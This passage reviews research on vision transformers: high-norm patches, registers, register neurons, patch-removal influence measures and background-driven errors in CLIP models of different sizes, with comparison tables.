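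In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments on more encoders. They confirmed the main results for the giant DINOv2 but found that high-norm patches also occur in smaller models. OpenCLIP-Base has about as many as OpenCLIP-Huge, or more, and the small DeiT-III also has some. DINOv2-Base and the original DINO have almost none.

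They also distinguish attention maps, which show the class token's weights, from feature maps, which show the norms of the output vectors. The earlier study treated the two as one. They look nearly identical in the giant DINOv2, but in DINOv2-Large, Baxevanakis and colleagues found images with a dominant bright spot in the attention map and nothing unusual at that place in the feature map. Checking the norms is therefore not enough to show that an attention map is sound.

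*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) instead defines the troublesome patches by attention. It calls a patch "rogue" if the patch contains no part of the object but receives more attention from the class token than any patch on the object. In DINOv2-Large, the norms of these patches began to rise at layer 18, so rogue patches in that encoder often have high norms too.

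The classification test gave similar results in two of the smaller encoders. The figures are accuracy on ImageNet from a single patch.

| Encoder | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 55.6% | 57.0% | 74.8% |
| OpenCLIP-Base | 59.2% | 69.5% | 75.8% |
| DeiT-III-Medium | 69.2% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| DINOv2-giant | 50.0% | 68.3% | 81.6% |

Baxevanakis and colleagues labelled the 2% of patches with the largest norms in each encoder as high-norm, so even DINOv2-Small has "high-norm" patches. Its small difference is what an encoder without real outliers should show. The loss of position information is less clear in the smaller encoders. In OpenCLIP-Base, high-norm patches gave the exact position slightly more often than ordinary ones (8.2% against 6.8%), although their average error was larger.

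If a researcher compared encoder sizes by how much attention falls on the object, DINOv2 might appear to get worse as it grows, because only its larger versions store information in the background. OpenCLIP might appear to get better from Base to Huge. Both trends could appear even if how much each encoder relies on the object did not change with size.

### Moving the stored information

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to move the high norms without retraining. They traced the norms to a few feed-forward units, which they call register neurons. In OpenCLIP-Base, fewer than ten units in one layer had consistently high activations at the affected patches.

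Their method copies each register neuron's highest activation to a chosen position and sets the rest to zero. The high norm then appears at that position and attracts the class token's attention. If the position is an extra blank token outside the image, the bright spots disappear from the picture. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 86.3% for DINOv2-Large, 76.4% for OpenCLIP-Large and 71.3% for OpenCLIP-Base, so where the high norm appeared made practically no difference to classification.

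The storage itself matters. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero everywhere instead of moving their activations, OpenCLIP-Base's accuracy dropped by about 20%.

They also moved the high norms onto the patches containing written words. CLIP, OpenAI's original image-text model, can misclassify an object if someone writes the name of a different object on it. Such attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time, but only 7.5% of the time after the high norms were moved. Blanking out the writing in the image worked about as well (7.6%). A patch can therefore attract a lot of attention when its content no longer affects the answer.

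### Tidy maps in large models

Registers make attention maps cleaner, but they also complicate comparisons between model sizes. Lappe and Giese measured how the class token divides its last-layer attention in four sizes of DINOv2 with registers, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. In the two smaller versions, most of the attention went to patches, while the two larger versions gave more of it to the registers, which do not appear in the map.

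To measure influence, Lappe and Giese also let the class token attend only to patches, or only to registers, in the last layer. In the two smaller versions, the patches alone reproduced the structure of the full output almost perfectly. The match weakened as the encoder grew, and in the giant version the registers reproduced the output better than the patches did. A classifier trained on the full output also did poorly in the two larger versions when given only the patches' contribution.

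In one image, the patch contribution from the giant version had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the full output, so the two vectors were almost at right angles, yet the attention map looked clean and sensible. This result means that last-layer maps become less faithful with size, at least in this family. It does not show whether large encoders use the object or the background, because the information in the registers still comes from the image, through earlier layers.

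Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, used a different score, the cosine similarity between each patch's vector and the class token's. The highest-scoring patch fell inside a box around the object in 42.7% of images for a vision transformer and 68.4% for a ResNet. Adding registers did not help the transformer, whose rate was then 41.5%.

Shi and colleagues describe this as a shortcut through the background. Yet the accuracy of ViT-Base did not fall when they hid the highest-scoring half of the input patches, but fell sharply when they hid the lowest-scoring 70%. The network evidently did not need what the high-scoring background patches originally showed. They themselves suggest that information about the object spreads into the background during training, which is different from predicting the label from the scenery.

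The score also has little to do with accuracy. As ViT-Base trained, its accuracy rose steadily while the share of images with the top patch on the object stayed between about 42% and 44%. When Shi and colleagues trained ViT-Small with attention limited to nearby patches in every layer, that share rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

### Removing one patch at a time

A more direct way to measure reliance is to remove part of the image and see whether the prediction changes. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, drop one patch at a time from the input. A transformer can process a shorter list of tokens, so they do not have to paint over the patch with grey or black, which might itself affect the prediction. For each patch *k*,

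influence of *k* = confidence in the correct label with all patches − confidence without *k*

They then compare patches inside and outside a box around the object:

maximum ratio = largest influence outside the box ÷ largest influence inside it

average ratio = average influence outside the box ÷ average influence inside it

Suppose a network is 90% confident that a picture shows a heron. Removing the most influential patch on the heron lowers its confidence to 80%, and removing the most influential patch of water lowers it to 86%. The influences are 0.10 and 0.04, so the maximum ratio is 0.04/0.10 = 0.4. A ratio above 1 means a patch outside the box had more influence than any patch inside it.

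Kang and colleagues applied this to three versions of ViT-Base, one pretrained with labels, one with DINO, and one with MAE, which trains a model to reconstruct hidden parts of images. The table covers 26,317 ImageNet images that all three classified correctly. The last column gives the correlation between the average ratio and the same ratio calculated from attention maps.

| Pretraining | Maximum ratio | Average ratio | Correlation with attention |
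|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

With architecture and size held fixed, changing the type of pretraining nearly halves the influence of the image area outside the box. Attention maps are a fair substitute for patch removal in DINO, but not in the other two encoders. This agrees with the finding that DINO lacks the high-norm patches seen in later encoders.

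The maximum ratio is biased upwards when the object is small. If the object covers 16 of 196 patches, the other 180 have many more chances to include one with a large influence. The measured ratio is higher for small objects. For the network trained on labels, it averages 0.88 when the box covers at most 40 patches and 0.51 when it covers more than 120. Kang and colleagues take the higher values as a sign that the measure detects shortcuts better when the object is small, but some of the difference may come from the larger number of patches outside the object.

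Removing single patches can also miss reliance on a large, uniform background. If 80 patches show water, removing one still leaves the network with 79. All three encoders were ViT-Base, so the results do not show whether size matters. Repeating the test on ViT-Tiny and ViT-Small would be simple, though it would take 196 extra predictions per image.

### Eighteen versions of CLIP

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, remove whole regions instead of single patches, and they did compare sizes. Their method works on image-text models:

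1. Group the patches of an image into clusters with similar vectors, such as the water, the sky and the bird.
2. For each cluster, block all attention to its patches in every layer.
3. Measure how far the similarity between the image and the phrase for the predicted class falls.
4. Turn these drops into a map and compare it with an outline of the object, which a segmentation program draws.

If the map for a wrong prediction overlaps mainly with the background, they call the error background-driven.

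To check the maps, they replaced pixels with noise, starting with those that each method ranked highest, and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. The area under the resulting curve should be small if the method finds the pixels that matter. With the correct label as the text, the area was 0.18 for their method, 0.38 for raw attention and 0.41 for attention rollout, the worst of the nine methods they compared. This is another reason not to rely on the rollout maps from Waterbirds, although the test used a different encoder.

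Agarwal and colleagues first examined CounterAnimals, a set of animal photographs with an easy half and a hard half that is supposed to contain unusual backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.2% of the errors on easy images and 7.3% of those on hard images were background-driven, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all images in each half. The background therefore accounts for roughly 1.4 points of the 14.5-point rise in the error rate. Many of the remaining errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Accuracy can thus drop on images with unusual backgrounds mainly for reasons other than the background.

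They then built a test set called COVAR. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each, such as a living room or a snowy landscape, producing 33,000 images. They also made versions in which they changed the viewpoint, rotated the image or made the object smaller within a larger scene.

The table compares versions of CLIP with the same pretraining data and image resolution. The last two columns show background-driven errors as a percentage of all images, calculated by multiplying the error rate by the share of errors that are background-driven.

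| Data and size | Accuracy, varied backgrounds | Background share of errors | Background errors, all images | Background errors, small objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Base | 52.2 | 15.6 | 7.5 | 25.4 |
| OpenAI, Large | 56.5 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 21.6 |
| DataComp-1B, Base | 55.7 | 14.2 | 6.3 | 22.2 |
| DataComp-1B, Large | 62.2 | 15.7 | 5.9 | 20.4 |
| LAION-2B, Large | 59.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 | 24.8 |
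| LAION-2B, Huge | 60.2 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 23.3 |
| LAION-2B, bigG | 61.6 | 17.8 | 6.8 | 21.7 |

Larger versions of an encoder are more accurate on varied backgrounds, but they make almost as many background-driven errors as smaller ones. Nearly all of the improvement comes from fewer errors of other kinds, so the background's share of errors often rises with size even though the number of background-driven errors does not. This is evidence against the claim that larger encoders generalise better because they rely on the right features, since accuracy on unfamiliar scenes improves here with little change in the errors that a shortcut would cause.

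For small objects, by contrast, background-driven errors fall with encoder size in all three groups, by about two to four points. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that larger models alone do not solve the problem, which is fair, since more than a fifth of the images still produce such errors. But size does seem to help somewhat. The larger encoders may rely less on the scene, or they may just recognise small objects more often, leaving fewer images where the scene could determine the answer.

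Patch width can matter more than encoder size. Two Base models trained on DataComp-1B have almost the same accuracy on varied backgrounds, but the share of errors driven by the background is 23.6% with 32-pixel patches and 14.2% with 16-pixel patches. Agarwal and colleagues write that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on the background. OpenAI's two Base models do not follow this pattern. Their shares are 14.0% with the wider patches and 15.6% with the narrower ones, though the narrower patches do better when the object is small.

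These figures count only wrong answers, so they leave out cases in which the background led to the right answer. The high-norm patches may also distort the figures. If a cluster of background patches stores information about the object, blocking those patches could lower the similarity score even when the encoder does not use the scenery. To find the size of this distortion, one could move the high norms to a blank token, as Jiang and colleagues did, and repeat the measurement on the same encoder.
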